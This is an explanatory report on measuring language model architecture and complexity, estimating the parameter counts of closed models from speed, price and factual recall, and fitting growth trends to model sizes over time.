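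Deeper models tend to perform better. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports a regression on 132 base models from a public leaderboard, in which depth was a highly significant predictor of performance alongside width and the inner width of the feed-forward part. But the deeper models might do better simply because they are larger. Adding blocks of a given width adds parameters, and the regression leaves out the parameter count because it is so closely correlated with the three predictors. The result therefore need not contradict Kaplan and colleagues, who found that a network's shape hardly matters at a fixed parameter count.

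A model may also make little use of some of its layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) studied Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The larger models had more layers that did meaningful work, but these made up about the same share of all layers as in the smaller models.

### Experts

The number of experts per layer seems to be the clearest case of rapid growth. Mixtral had 8 at the end of 2023. Jaggi lists 256 for DeepSeek-V3 and 384 for Kimi K2, from 2025. Qwen3.5-397B has 512, and Kimi K3 has 896.

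The rise from 8 to 896 routed experts per layer describes a particular group of open-weight models since Mixtral, and is not a reliable guide to earlier or later models. Mistral Small 4, released in 2026, has only 128 per layer, and Google's Switch-C, a research model from 2021, already had 2,048.

Experts have also become much smaller. Each Mixtral expert has 176 million parameters, while each Qwen3.5-397B expert has 3 × 4,096 × 1,024 = 12.6 million. Between these two models, the number of experts per layer rose 64-fold, but their combined parameters rose less than fivefold, from 1.4 to 6.4 billion. Jaggi's experiments include two versions of a model in which the experts hold the same total number of parameters and do the same amount of arithmetic, although one version has four times as many experts. That version has 32 experts per layer and runs 8 of them for each token, while the other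 has 8 experts that are four times as wide and runs 2.

Splitting experts into smaller ones gives the router more choices. Mixtral can pick 2 of 8 experts in 28 ways, while Qwen3.5-397B can pick 10 of 512 in about 3 × 10²⁰ ways. Many researchers think that richer combinations improve quality. The comparison by Liew and colleagues is consistent with this, since smaller experts had about 1 percent lower loss. Still, the number of possible combinations is a poor measure of complexity, because models use very few of them. Jaggi cites a study of the PathMoE model that found that tokens concentrate on a small fraction of the possible paths through the experts.

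An expert count is most informative when reported with the inner width of each expert and the number of experts that run for each token. Shared experts should also be listed separately. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, has 512 routed experts and one shared expert in every layer, so "512 experts" and "513 experts" are both defensible.

### Tensor operations

Neurons, layers and experts are units of particular kinds of network. In *On the Architectural Complexity of Neural Networks*, Cooper, Meyer and colleagues (2026) propose counts that apply to any design. They start from tensors, which are grids of numbers with any number of axes. A list has one axis, a table has two, and a color image has three (height, width and color channel). A tensor operation combines tensors to make a new one.

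The complexity signature consists of five counts. In a fully connected layer without biases, Y = XW, the input matrix X has a row for each token and a column for each input. The weight matrix W has a row for each input and a column for each output.

| Count | Definition | Fully connected layer |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Number of operations | 1, the multiplication |
| Tensors | Number of tensors | 2, X and W |
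| Arity | Most tensors in any one operation | 2, X and W |
| Order | Most distinct axes in any one operation | 3, for tokens, inputs and outputs |
| Coupling-arity | Most axes that any one operation matches with each other | 2, the columns of X and the rows of W |

The multiplication matches each column of X with a row of W, so those two axes count as one toward the order. The signature is therefore (1, 2, 2, 3, 2), whether the layer has three inputs or 12,288. For the same reason, the smallest and largest GPT-3 models share a signature, although the largest has 1,400 times as many parameters.

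Cooper and colleagues calculated signatures for eight architectures, using what they consider the core block of each:

| Architecture | Year | Operations | Tensors | Arity | Order | Coupling-arity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 1986 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Convolutional network | 1998, 2012 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| ResNet | 2016 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
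| Poly-Net | 2020 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| MO-Net | 2024 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| ViM | 2024 | 27 | 45 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| TT-Net | 2025 | 5 | 11 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The years refer to formal publication, which for ResNet was 2016. Convolution has an order of 6 because it needs two axes for position in the image, two for position within the filter, and one each for input and output channels. A ResNet block performs three operations, since it applies two convolutions and then adds its input to the result. The last four architectures are mostly image models and are much less widely used. ViM, or Vision Mamba, adapts a sequence model that carries a running state from one step to the next.

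### How much of a trend there is

According to Cooper and colleagues, convolution, ResNet and the transformer were major advances that each brought a new kind of complexity. Convolution was the first to increase order, ResNet the first to increase the numbers of operations and tensors, and the transformer the first to increase arity. They write that the complexity of core blocks "has exploded" since then.

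The table has too few architectures to estimate a growth rate. The jump to 27 operations comes from ViM alone. Without it, the count goes from 3 in 2017 to 5 in 2025. Order fell with the introduction of the transformer. The trend also depends on which architectures are included. GoogLeNet's basic block, from 2014, contains six convolutions, so including it would move the first increase in operations to before ResNet.

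The core blocks also don't cover comparable parts of the models. ViM's signature covers a whole processing block, but includes only one pass through its internal loop. The transformer's signature covers self-attention but leaves out the feed-forward part, which contains two thirds of a standard block's parameters.

The most serious problem is that one calculation can have several signatures. Self-attention is usually written as five matrix multiplications. Three produce the queries, keys and values, one compares queries with keys, and one applies the resulting scores to the values. Counted separately, they give a signature of (5, 9, 2, 3, 2). Cooper and colleagues merge operations wherever no nonlinear function separates them, because they regard fewer operations as simpler. In self-attention, they merge the calculation of the keys with the comparison, and the calculation of the values with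 the last step. That leaves three operations, two of which now combine three tensors, and a signature of (3, 7, 3, 4, 2). The transformer's increase in arity, one of the main findings, appears only after this merging. Cooper and colleagues explain this choice openly and apply it throughout, but another rule would change the measured history of model complexity.

Even their own rule can give different results. Real transformers have several attention heads and a matrix that processes the heads' combined output. If the core block includes both, the last step can include that matrix too. It then combines four tensors: the attention scores, the input, the value matrix and the output matrix. Three of these share the axis that runs over the heads. The 2017 transformer would then have an arity of 4 and a coupling-arity of 3, values that the table first shows in 2024 and 2025.

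The tensor counts are also slightly inconsistent. Those for ResNet and the transformer include the output Y, but those for the fully connected and convolutional layers omit it. Including it would raise both from 2 to 3 without changing the order of events. Anyone extending the table to other architectures should first decide whether to count the output and whether to count nonlinear functions, which Cooper and colleagues define as operations but leave out of these totals.

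### More structure with fewer parameters

Cooper and colleagues also used their framework to generate new designs. They took the first stage of an existing image classifier, either ResNet34 or a transformer called Swin, and attached one random block. For each block, they randomly chose two to five operations, then the tensors each operation would combine and the axes it would match. They trained 3,028 such models, 1,015 of them on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes.

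Accuracy varied widely, and many blocks made the model worse than the first stage alone. The highlighted design reached 65.52 percent on CIFAR-100 with 198,342 parameters, while MobileNetV2, a compact classifier from Google, reached 64.29 percent with 2.5 million.

An operation on many tensors can save parameters by building a large set of weights out of small ones. One of the generated operations multiplies its input by three learned tensors with two, three and three axes. If every axis has length 8, these hold 64 + 512 + 512 = 1,088 parameters. Together they act like a single five-axis weight tensor, which would need 8⁵ = 32,768 parameters. But the small tensors can't reproduce every possible large one. The highlighted design also uses some weights in more than one operation.

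The comparison with MobileNetV2 is weaker than it looks. The new design's lead shrank from 1.23 to 0.63 percentage points with 120 passes through the training data instead of 50. With 10,000 test images, each accuracy has a sampling error of about half a point. Cooper and colleagues chose the design from 502 ResNet-based candidates for CIFAR-100, which favors candidates that scored well by chance, although they averaged its accuracy over three training runs. MobileNetV2 was designed for much larger images, and it ran here with the training settings of the ResNet-based models. Most of the new design's accuracy came from the borrowed ResNet stage, which has 152,000 of the parameters and reached 62.2 percent by itself after 120 passes. The new block did well for its size, adding 4.1 points with 46,342 parameters.

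The experiment can't show that more complex operations are better in general, because it included almost no simple blocks for comparison. Only 41 of the 3,028 models had an arity of 2, the value for ordinary layers, while 2,330 had an arity of 4. Cooper and colleagues present the highlighted design only as a sign of promise, and they caution that their framework gives no insight into what a network computes or how it trains.

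A model with fewer parameters can have structurally more complex blocks. The highlighted block has the signature (4, 12, 4, 9, 3). Cooper and colleagues give no signature for MobileNetV2, but by their rules its standard block, which has three convolutions and an addition, comes to (4, 8, 2, 5, 2). The new block is at least as complex on all five counts, in a model with less than a tenth of the parameters. As a whole network, however, MobileNetV2 is more complex when measured by number of operations. It stacks 17 blocks and performs about 60 operations in total, compared with about 15 for the new design.

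## How to estimate the size of an undisclosed model

The counts so far all start from a configuration that the developer has published. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish neither the configurations nor the parameter counts of their leading models, so outsiders have to estimate size from what they can observe when using them. One method uses how fast the model generates text and what the developer charges for it. Another uses how many questions about obscure facts the model answers correctly. With either method, an error of a factor of two or three is normal.

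### Serving speed and price

In the Epoch AI newsletter article *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o has around 200 billion parameters. The method relies on large models being slow and expensive to run. To produce a token, the chips have to read the parameters it uses from memory, which takes longer when there are more of them. The chips can process many users' requests in one batch, reading the parameters once for all of them. A bigger batch makes each token cheaper, but each user waits longer for it. Every model therefore has a curve of possible combinations of speed and cost, and a smaller model can run faster at the same cost or more cheaply at the same speed.

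Erdil collected these speeds and prices in late 2024:

| Model | Output tokens per second for each user | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not given | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | at most about 55 | $30 |
| GPT-4o | 100 to 150 | $10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 |

The table suggests that GPT-4o is much smaller than GPT-4, but estimating how much smaller requires a cost model. Erdil assumed that an hour on an H200, an Nvidia chip, costs $3. At $10 per million output tokens, and ignoring what users pay for input tokens, a chip has to produce 300,000 tokens an hour, or 83 a second, to cover that cost. If OpenAI charged four times its chip costs, the chip would have to produce 333 tokens a second across all the users in a batch, while still giving each user at least 100 tokens a second.

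Erdil used an internal Epoch AI model of such costs to draw the curves for GPT-4, which the article assumes has 1.8 trillion parameters, and for scaled-down versions of it. Depending on the markup, a version about an eighth as large, or 225 billion parameters, fits GPT-4o's speed and price. Erdil rounds this to 200 billion and says the estimate could easily be off by a factor of 2.

The estimate depends most on the assumed markup. According to Erdil, a very well optimized setup might serve even the original GPT-4 at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's speed and price and break even. If Anthropic charged no markup, Sonnet could therefore have had 1.8 trillion parameters. Erdil guessed 400 billion, because Anthropic probably charged well above cost and because Sonnet hardly slowed down on inputs of 100,000 tokens.

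The estimate also assumes that GPT-4o has the proportions attributed to GPT-4, because Erdil's curves describe models with those proportions. OpenAI has never confirmed them or the 1.8 trillion total. Speed depends mostly on active parameters, so if GPT-4o uses a smaller share of its parameters for each token than GPT-4 does, it could be just as fast with a much larger total. Quantization also affects speed, since it reduces the amount of data the chips have to read.

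Prices have also become harder to interpret. In September 2026 Epoch AI noted that OpenAI doubles its input price and raises its output price by 50% when a request to GPT-5.6 exceeds 272,000 input tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rate at any length. The delay before the first output token grew with the square of the input length for two GPT-5.6 models but almost in proportion to it for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Models of equal size could therefore differ greatly in speed on long inputs. Erdil mostly avoided this problem by using short requests for the main comparison.

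Timing can also be used to estimate a model's size without prices. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) first estimate a model's width from its responses, then combine the width with the delay before the first token to estimate its depth and parameter count. They tested the method on 32 open models, whose sizes are known, and the estimated parameter counts came within 53 percent of the true ones for models above 3 billion parameters. Erdil's stated error is about the same, but it is a judgment rather than a test result. With a closed model, the user doesn't know which chips are running it or how many other requests those chips are handling, and both affect the delay.

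### Factual recall

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) estimates a model's size from the facts it can recall. To give the year an obscure college opened, a model has to have stored it, because it can't work out the year as it could the answer to an arithmetic problem. Each parameter can hold only a few bits, so the number of such facts a model can recall is evidence of how many parameters it has, whatever chips it runs on.

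The test has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. Six models of increasing size, called landmarks, define the tiers. A question belongs to tier 4, for example, if the fourth landmark answers it correctly and the third does not. Tier 7 holds the questions that none of the six could answer. Most of the hard questions come from the database Wikidata or ask about the work of little-known computer scientists.

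| Tier | Landmark | Example | Gain per tenfold size (points) | GPT-5.5's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Capital of Norway | 7.2 | 100% |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 14.4 | 100% |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | 27.5 | 99% |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 29.7 | 96% |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 22.4 | 95% |
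| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (undisclosed) | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 7.7 | 67% |
| 7 | None | Country where Tadekho Hill is | 2.2 | 20% |

A model's accuracy is the average of its seven tier scores. Li fitted a line to the accuracy of 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

Accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(N)

Here N is the total parameter count in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 percentage points of accuracy, the average of the seven gains in the table. Total parameters fit the accuracy of mixture-of-experts models considerably better than active parameters do, presumably because all the experts store facts.

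To estimate an unknown size, one solves the equation for N:

N = 10^((accuracy − 0.242) / 0.159)

GPT-5.5 answered 82.6 percent of the questions correctly. The exponent is 0.584 / 0.159 = 3.67, and 10^3.67 is about 4,700, so the estimate is 4,700 billion parameters, or 4.7 trillion.

Small errors in accuracy cause large errors in estimated size. A change of five percentage points multiplies or divides the estimate by 10^(0.05 / 0.159) ≈ 2.06. The estimate for GPT-5.5 would be 2.3 trillion parameters at 77.6 percent accuracy and 9.7 trillion at 87.6 percent.

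Li tested the line by leaving out one open-weight model at a time, refitting the line to the others, and predicting the omitted model's size. Half the predictions were within a factor of 1.48 of the actual size, and 72 percent were within a factor of 2. The 90 percent prediction interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in either direction, equivalent to about 8 points of accuracy.

These figures make the method look somewhat more accurate than it is, since Li had excluded models that refuse too many questions or that later training had damaged. Nobody can screen closed models this way, because recognizing a damaged model requires knowing its real size. Individual errors can be much larger. The line puts DeepSeek V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, at 1.5 trillion. It puts DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion, at 181 billion when it answers directly and at 2.2 trillion when it writes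 out its reasoning first. The estimates from direct answers would make Flash eight times the size of Pro, although Pro is almost six times the size of Flash.

Extrapolation is a further problem for the largest closed models. GPT-5.5 can gain almost nothing more in the first five tiers, so a larger model could score higher only in tiers 6 and 7, where accuracy hardly rises with size among the open models. The line stays straight only if those two tiers become steeper above a trillion parameters. Li expects this because each tier should follow an S-shaped curve that starts to climb at a different size, but the calibration has only two anchors in that range, at about 1.0 and 1.6 trillion. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, would be a useful third anchor.

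### Three sizes for GPT-5.5

The 4.7 trillion figure is the third estimate for GPT-5.5 from this test. The first version of Li's paper gave 9.7 trillion, which spread widely on social media. *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Benjamin and Lawrence, 2026) then reran the analysis from Li's published code.

They found that the code did not match the paper. In the first version, a correct answer earned one point, a refusal earned nothing and a wrong answer lost a point. A model that guessed a lot could therefore score below zero on a hard tier. The paper stated that such scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero.

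The floor makes the line much flatter, because small models guess far more than large ones when they don't know the answer. With the floor, models under a billion parameters scored about 0.05 and those above 500 billion about 0.57. Without it, the small models fell to about −0.39 and the large ones only to 0.51. On the flatter line, the same difference in score corresponds to a much larger difference in size.

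Benjamin and Lawrence also removed 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong (the categories they list add up to 133). One question was which country Cape Simpson is in, with Greenland as the expected answer, though Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson. Many others were about researchers who share a name with another researcher. With both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 was about 1.5 trillion parameters.

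They did not present this estimate as the model's real size. They think the gap between the two results shows how unreliable the original method was. The version without the floor follows the paper's description more closely, but it fits the open-weight models less well, so it is not a better way to estimate size.

In the revised paper, Li credits their criticism and no longer penalizes wrong answers, so no tier score can fall below zero and the floor has no effect. Li also removed 89 ambiguous or incorrect questions.

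| Analysis | Wrong answer | Negative tier scores | GPT-5.5 (trillions) | 90% interval (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, first version | −1 | Raised to zero | 9.7 | 3.2 to 29 |
| Benjamin and Lawrence | −1 | Kept | 1.5 | 0.3 to 8.3 |
| Li, revised | 0 | Cannot occur | 4.7 | 1.5 to 15.1 |

The new scoring rule explains little of the drop from 9.7 to 4.7 trillion. When Li applied the old rule, floor included, to the revised data, the result was 4.9 trillion. Li reports that removing the flawed questions moved the estimates by less than 5 percent. But the line also became steeper, which lowers the estimates for the highest-scoring models. Under the old rule, it now rises by 16.5 points per tenfold increase in size, compared with 14.7 in the first version.

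Dropping the penalty is reasonable, mainly because it leaves the analyst fewer settings to adjust. The fit to the open-weight models isn't enough to decide the question. A quarter-point penalty with the floor predicts those models slightly better and gives 4.1 trillion parameters, while a two-point penalty without the floor predicts them much worse and gives just under 1 trillion. The 90 percent interval doesn't include this uncertainty about scoring.

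Li directed the work by voice while a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper. The revised version still needs careful reading because some inconsistencies remain. For example, the text lists NVIDIA's Nemotron-70B as one of the worst misses, with a prediction of about 490 billion parameters, but the full results list 86 billion.

### Models that refuse to answer

Without a penalty for wrong answers, a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses has an advantage over one that refuses. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 61.9 percent of the questions correctly, which gives an estimate of 236 billion parameters, with an interval of 74 to 753 billion. The same method, without written-out reasoning, gives about 1.3 trillion for Opus 4.6 and 538 billion for Opus 4.7. For these estimates to be right, Anthropic would have had to shrink its model more than fivefold in two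 releases. Li attributes the decline to the later models' much higher refusal rates.

The effect is clearest in two versions of Claude Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15 percent of the tier 5 questions and scored 72.6 percent overall, which corresponds to an estimated 1.1 trillion parameters. Sonnet 4 refused 85 percent of them and scored 51.1 percent, which corresponds to 49 billion. Estimates can also differ widely for a single model, as with Claude Opus 4.1, which comes to about 100 billion parameters when it answers directly and 847 billion when it reasons first.

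A penalty for wrong answers moves the estimates the other way. If each wrong answer loses two points, and tier scores can't go below zero, the estimate for Opus 4.7 rises from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion parameters. The estimate for GPT-4.1, which almost never refuses to answer, falls from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion.

Li treats the size estimates for models that often refuse to answer as lower bounds, assuming that these models store some of the answers they don't give. This is plausible, but Li concedes that nobody can measure it directly. The estimates also aren't strict lower bounds, because some models, such as V4-Flash, store far more knowledge than the line predicts for their size. For such a model, even an estimate lowered by refusals could be too high.

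*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) instead tests how well models have memorized well-known texts. One of its two methods only determines which of two models is larger. The other converts the results into a parameter count, again as a lower bound. For closed models, the results matched the order of size within developers' product lines. They also suggested that models grew substantially between generations at some developers and stayed under a firm size ceiling at others. This approach doesn't depend on models answering questions about obscure people, so it would be a useful second check on size estimates for the Claude models.

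### Checking the methods against each other

Both main methods give an estimate for GPT-4o. It scored 65.4 percent on Li's test, which the revised line converts to about 390 billion parameters, with an interval of roughly 120 billion to 1.2 trillion. Li's first version had put it at 720 billion. Erdil's estimate of 200 billion is inside the revised interval, and 390 billion is just within Erdil's factor-of-2 margin. The methods use almost entirely separate evidence, so their agreement is some support for a size in the low hundreds of billions.

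The estimates from recall and from speed and price agree much less about GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 68.6 percent on Li's test, equivalent to 620 billion parameters, or about a third of the 1.8 trillion that Erdil assumes. GPT-4o is therefore about 60 percent as large as GPT-4 based on recall, but an eighth as large based on speed and price. A model an eighth the size should score 14 points lower on Li's test, but GPT-4o scored only 3 points lower. GPT-4o may recall unusually many facts for its size, GPT-4 may recall unusually few, or the 1.8 trillion figure may be wrong. If that figure is right, and recall understates the size of both models by the same factor, GPT-4o would have about 1.1 trillion parameters, and the agreement between recall and Erdil's estimate for GPT-4o would be a coincidence.

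A developer's own disclosure makes a better check. Alan D. Thompson, who publishes a table of model sizes, quotes xAI's chief executive as stating in November 2025 that Grok-3 and Grok-4 are based on a 3-trillion-parameter model. Li's estimates are 2.1 and 2.0 trillion, about a third too low but well within their intervals. Since the two models share a base model, they count as one test. Four months before the disclosure, Thompson had put both at about 3 trillion, judging from their benchmark results, their running costs and what xAI had revealed about its computing cluster. This was closer than Li's estimates, but Thompson picked the example to illustrate the approach, and one accurate estimate isn't enough to establish its error rate.

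### Newer models and rumors

Li's revised paper estimates the size of some models from 2026, including Claude Fable 5 at 3.5 trillion parameters, with an interval of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion, and Claude Sonnet 5 at 584 billion, with an interval of 183 billion to 1.9 trillion. The estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro is 7.3 trillion, but Li leaves it out of the main results because the model is the landmark for tier 6. That tier consists of questions the model answered correctly, which inflates its score there.

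The figure of 10 trillion parameters that circulated for OpenAI's newest models in August 2026 has no such basis. *OpenAI завершила предтренировку модели Bel с более чем 10 трлн параметров* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reported a leaker's claim that OpenAI had finished pretraining a model code-named Bel with more than 10 trillion total parameters. The leaker said Bel was meant for the models after GPT-6, while GPT-6 would come from an earlier model called Doug. TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, a Chinese article from the same month, instead attributes the rumored 10 trillion to GPT-6. It also mentions an estimate of 8 trillion for Mythos 5 without explaining where it comes from, and wrongly names OpenAI, rather than Anthropic, as that model's developer. The leaker may be right about Bel, but readers cannot tell how far off the number could be.

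### How to quote an estimate

A usable sentence about GPT-5.5 would be: "Li (2026, revised version) estimates from GPT-5.5's factual recall that the model has about 5 trillion total parameters, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 15 trillion." The version matters because the estimate in the first version was twice as high. The estimate is given to one significant digit because the method isn't precise enough to justify a second.

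- Say whether the estimate is of total or active parameters and, if it is based on speed, what shape of model it assumes.
- Don't use a recall estimate, which is a total, as N in C = 6ND. For a mixture-of-experts model the result could be more than ten times too high.
- Check how often the model refused. If it refused often, quote the estimate as a probable minimum.
- Don't rank models whose estimates are close. If the errors of two recall estimates are independent, the ratio between them is uncertain by a factor of about 5 in either direction. GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion and Claude Fable 5 at 3.5 trillion could easily be the other way around.
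- Call a rumor a rumor, and trace it to the first person who made the claim. Ten articles that repeat one leaker are still one source.

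## How to fit a trend to model sizes over time

With sizes and release dates for enough models, one can estimate how fast models have grown. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to decide which models to include and which of their parameters to count. For the same few years, those choices can change the estimated growth rate from 5 percent a year to more than 50 percent.

### From sizes to a doubling time

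Model sizes cover so many orders of magnitude that on an ordinary chart all but the largest would lie flat along the bottom. Trend studies therefore plot the logarithm of the size against the release date. A quantity that grows by the same factor every year then forms a straight line:

log₁₀(N) = a + b × t

Here N is the size, t is the date in years, and b is the slope in orders of magnitude per year. Least squares, the usual fitting method, picks the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. Because the logarithm of 2 is 0.301, the doubling time in years is 0.301 / b. A slope of 0.1 means doubling in three years, 0.3 in one year, and 0.9 in four months.

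Two models are enough to define a line, so OpenAI's GPT series is a simple example. Erdil gives 117 million parameters for GPT-1, 175 billion for GPT-3 two years later, and 1.8 trillion for GPT-4 two years and nine months after GPT-3, although OpenAI has never confirmed the GPT-4 figure. For GPT-5.5, which was available by April 2026, the table uses Li's estimate from factual recall and both ends of its 90 percent interval.

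| From | To | Months | Growth | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | GPT-3 | 24 | 1,500-fold | 1.59 | 2.3 months |
| GPT-3 | GPT-4 | 33 | 10-fold | 0.37 | 10 months |
| GPT-4 | GPT-5.5, if 1.5 trillion | 37 | 0.8-fold | −0.03 | none, slight shrinkage |
| GPT-4 | GPT-5.5, if 4.7 trillion | 37 | 2.6-fold | 0.14 | 27 months |
| GPT-4 | GPT-5.5, if 15.1 trillion | 37 | 8.4-fold | 0.30 | 12 months |

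The last three rows also mix two kinds of evidence, since the 1.8 trillion for GPT-4 doesn't come from Li's test. Li's line puts GPT-4 at only about 620 billion. With recall estimates at both ends, the growth is 7.6-fold and the doubling time is 13 months instead of 27. Using one method throughout is usually better, because if it misjudges both models by the same factor, the error cancels out. Errors that affect only one of the models remain, and here they are large enough that the doubling time could be anywhere from 7 months to more than 5 years.

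A line through two points always fits them perfectly, so it doesn't show how far other models deviate from it. Measuring that requires a dataset of more than two models.

### The first two datasets

Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón published the first large collection in 2021, as Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*. It covered 139 systems, the oldest from 1952. From 2000 until between 2016 and 2018, model sizes doubled every 18 to 24 months in all the domains they studied. Language model sizes then began doubling every 4 to 8 months, or every 3 to 5 months according to another passage on the same page. Both ranges are rough because the authors estimated the slopes by eye. They saw no jump in 2011 or 2012, when deep learning took off, and took this as weak evidence that deep learning had continued an existing trend until it overtook other methods.

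A year later, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) fitted regression lines to a larger collection of systems in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*. The stated total is 238 systems in the paper and 237 in the summary on Epoch AI's website, although the groups add up to 238 in both.

| Period and group | Systems | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
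| 1952 to 2018, all | 109 | 0.1 | 39 months | 0.62 |
| 2018 to 2022, all | 129 | 0.9 | 4 months | 0.31 |
| 2018 to 2022, 20 billion parameters or fewer | 102 | 0.5 | 8 months | 0.25 |
| 2018 to 2022, 70 billion parameters or more | 27 | 0 | none | 0.00 |

The doubling times come from unrounded slopes, so a slope of 0.1 goes with 39 months rather than 36. R² is the share of the variation in log size that the release date accounts for. After 2018 it was only 31 percent, because notable models from the same year differed enormously in size. The slope looks precise, with a stated range of 0.9 to 1.0, but it describes how the average moved and is of little use for guessing the size of the next model.

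The two studies give different doubling times for model sizes before 2018, 18 to 24 months in one and 39 months in the other, mainly because they start at different dates. The shorter doubling time applies from 2000, while the 39-month figure comes from a regression line that goes back to 1952 and covers decades of slow growth with very few systems. About 80 percent of the systems date from after 2010. The two rates are compatible if sizes doubled every four to five years before 2000. By the table's endpoints, a typical system had about 10 parameters in 1952 and 30 million in 2018. Halving the 30 million every 18 to 24 months back to 2000 gives about 7,000 to 60,000 parameters, and growing from 10 parameters to that size in 48 years takes a doubling every 46 to 60 months.

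Sevilla and his coauthors acknowledged favoring academic papers, publications in English and systems they found interesting. They said they also tended to include papers that made the parameter count easy to find, especially papers about models built to test how large a model could be. This tendency matters most when estimating a growth rate, because such papers are mostly recent and would steepen the trend line.

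The criteria for including a model have also changed. In 2022 a system needed more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, a record on a relevant benchmark or an important deployment. Epoch AI now also accepts any model that cost over a million dollars to train, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the database. Hardly any model from before 2015 could have qualified by cost, and the ones that do now are mostly large. Small models still have to meet one of the older criteria. Some of the growth in model size in a sample like this could therefore come from the selection criteria.

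The choice of domain can matter even more. The largest system in the 2021 collection was a Facebook recommender system with 12 trillion parameters, more than four times as many as Kimi K3. If it is plotted with language models, the size of the largest model appears to have decreased since 2021. A trend is easier to interpret if it covers one kind of model and uses the same inclusion rule throughout. For the largest models, one such rule is to take the top five at each date, as Epoch AI does when tracking training compute at the frontier.

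### One line or two: the parameter gap

The lower half of the table splits the models of 2018 to 2022 by size because Villalobos and colleagues found almost no language models from 2020 on with between 20 and 70 billion parameters. Many were smaller, and a fair number were larger. They call this the parameter gap and credit Derek Jones with spotting it first.

To test whether chance could explain the gap, they assumed a single exponential trend with random scatter around it. They drew 238 artificial sizes for the real publication dates, measured the widest empty stretch between two groups of at least ten models, and repeated this 10,000 times. They put the probability of a gap as wide as the real one at about 1 in 100,000, which is too small to measure with 10,000 runs and so must involve some extrapolation. The estimate also depends on treating image, game and language systems as one population,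 although language models were already much larger than the rest. For language models alone, the probability was 2 percent, which is still evidence against chance but much weaker.

The dataset's selection rules made the gap look emptier than it was. The dataset included only the largest model from each paper, which left out the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM and the 39-billion-parameter version of HyperCLOVA, a Korean model. It also left out a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model that didn't meet the criteria for notability.

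The paper considers several explanations for the gap in model sizes and keeps two. The first is that a single machine with 8 or 16 chips could train a model of up to about 20 billion parameters, and anything larger had to be split across machines, which took a lot of engineering. Once a team had done that work, it had little reason to stop at 30 billion. The second is that GPT-3 was ten times as large as any earlier language model, so teams that wanted to beat it built something at least comparable, while teams with other aims kept their models small. Villalobos and colleagues think the evidence favors the second explanation, since most of the smaller models did have other aims, such as generating Arabic text or trying out a new algorithm. But they note that Word2Vec, a 2013 method for representing words as lists of numbers, was also about ten times as large as its predecessors, and no gap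 followed.

The estimated growth rate depends on whether one line or two are fitted to the data. A single line gives 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, while two lines give 0.5 for the smaller models and zero for the larger ones. Villalobos and colleagues lean toward two lines but warn of overfitting, because they had already split the data by date before splitting it again by size.

A more basic problem is that splitting models by size makes the trend in each half look flatter than the overall trend, even if all the models follow the same one. The lower half loses its large recent models, and the upper half loses its small early ones. The method itself therefore causes some of the drop from 0.9 to 0.5 and 0. Splitting by date, or by a property such as dense versus mixture-of-experts, doesn't have this effect.

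A flat group also shows why a doubling time should be quoted with its slope. For the models above the gap, the paper gives a doubling time of 209 months, while the summary by Villalobos and colleagues gives minus 14 months. Neither number is meaningful, because when the slope is close to zero, a tiny difference in slope produces a huge difference in doubling time. It is better to write "no trend".

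The single line would have given forecasts far too high for later models. Growth of 0.9 orders of magnitude a year from GPT-3 in May 2020 would have produced models with over 100,000 trillion parameters by December 2026. The slower line, starting from 20 billion parameters in mid-2022, gives a much better forecast of 2 or 3 trillion, about the size of the largest open-weight models today. The close match is partly luck, because the starting point of 20 billion was the upper edge of the smaller group, which was just where the gap began.

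The gap itself has closed, as Villalobos and colleagues expected. Mixtral 8x7B, Qwen 3 32B and the Code World Model all fall inside it.

### The break after GPT-4

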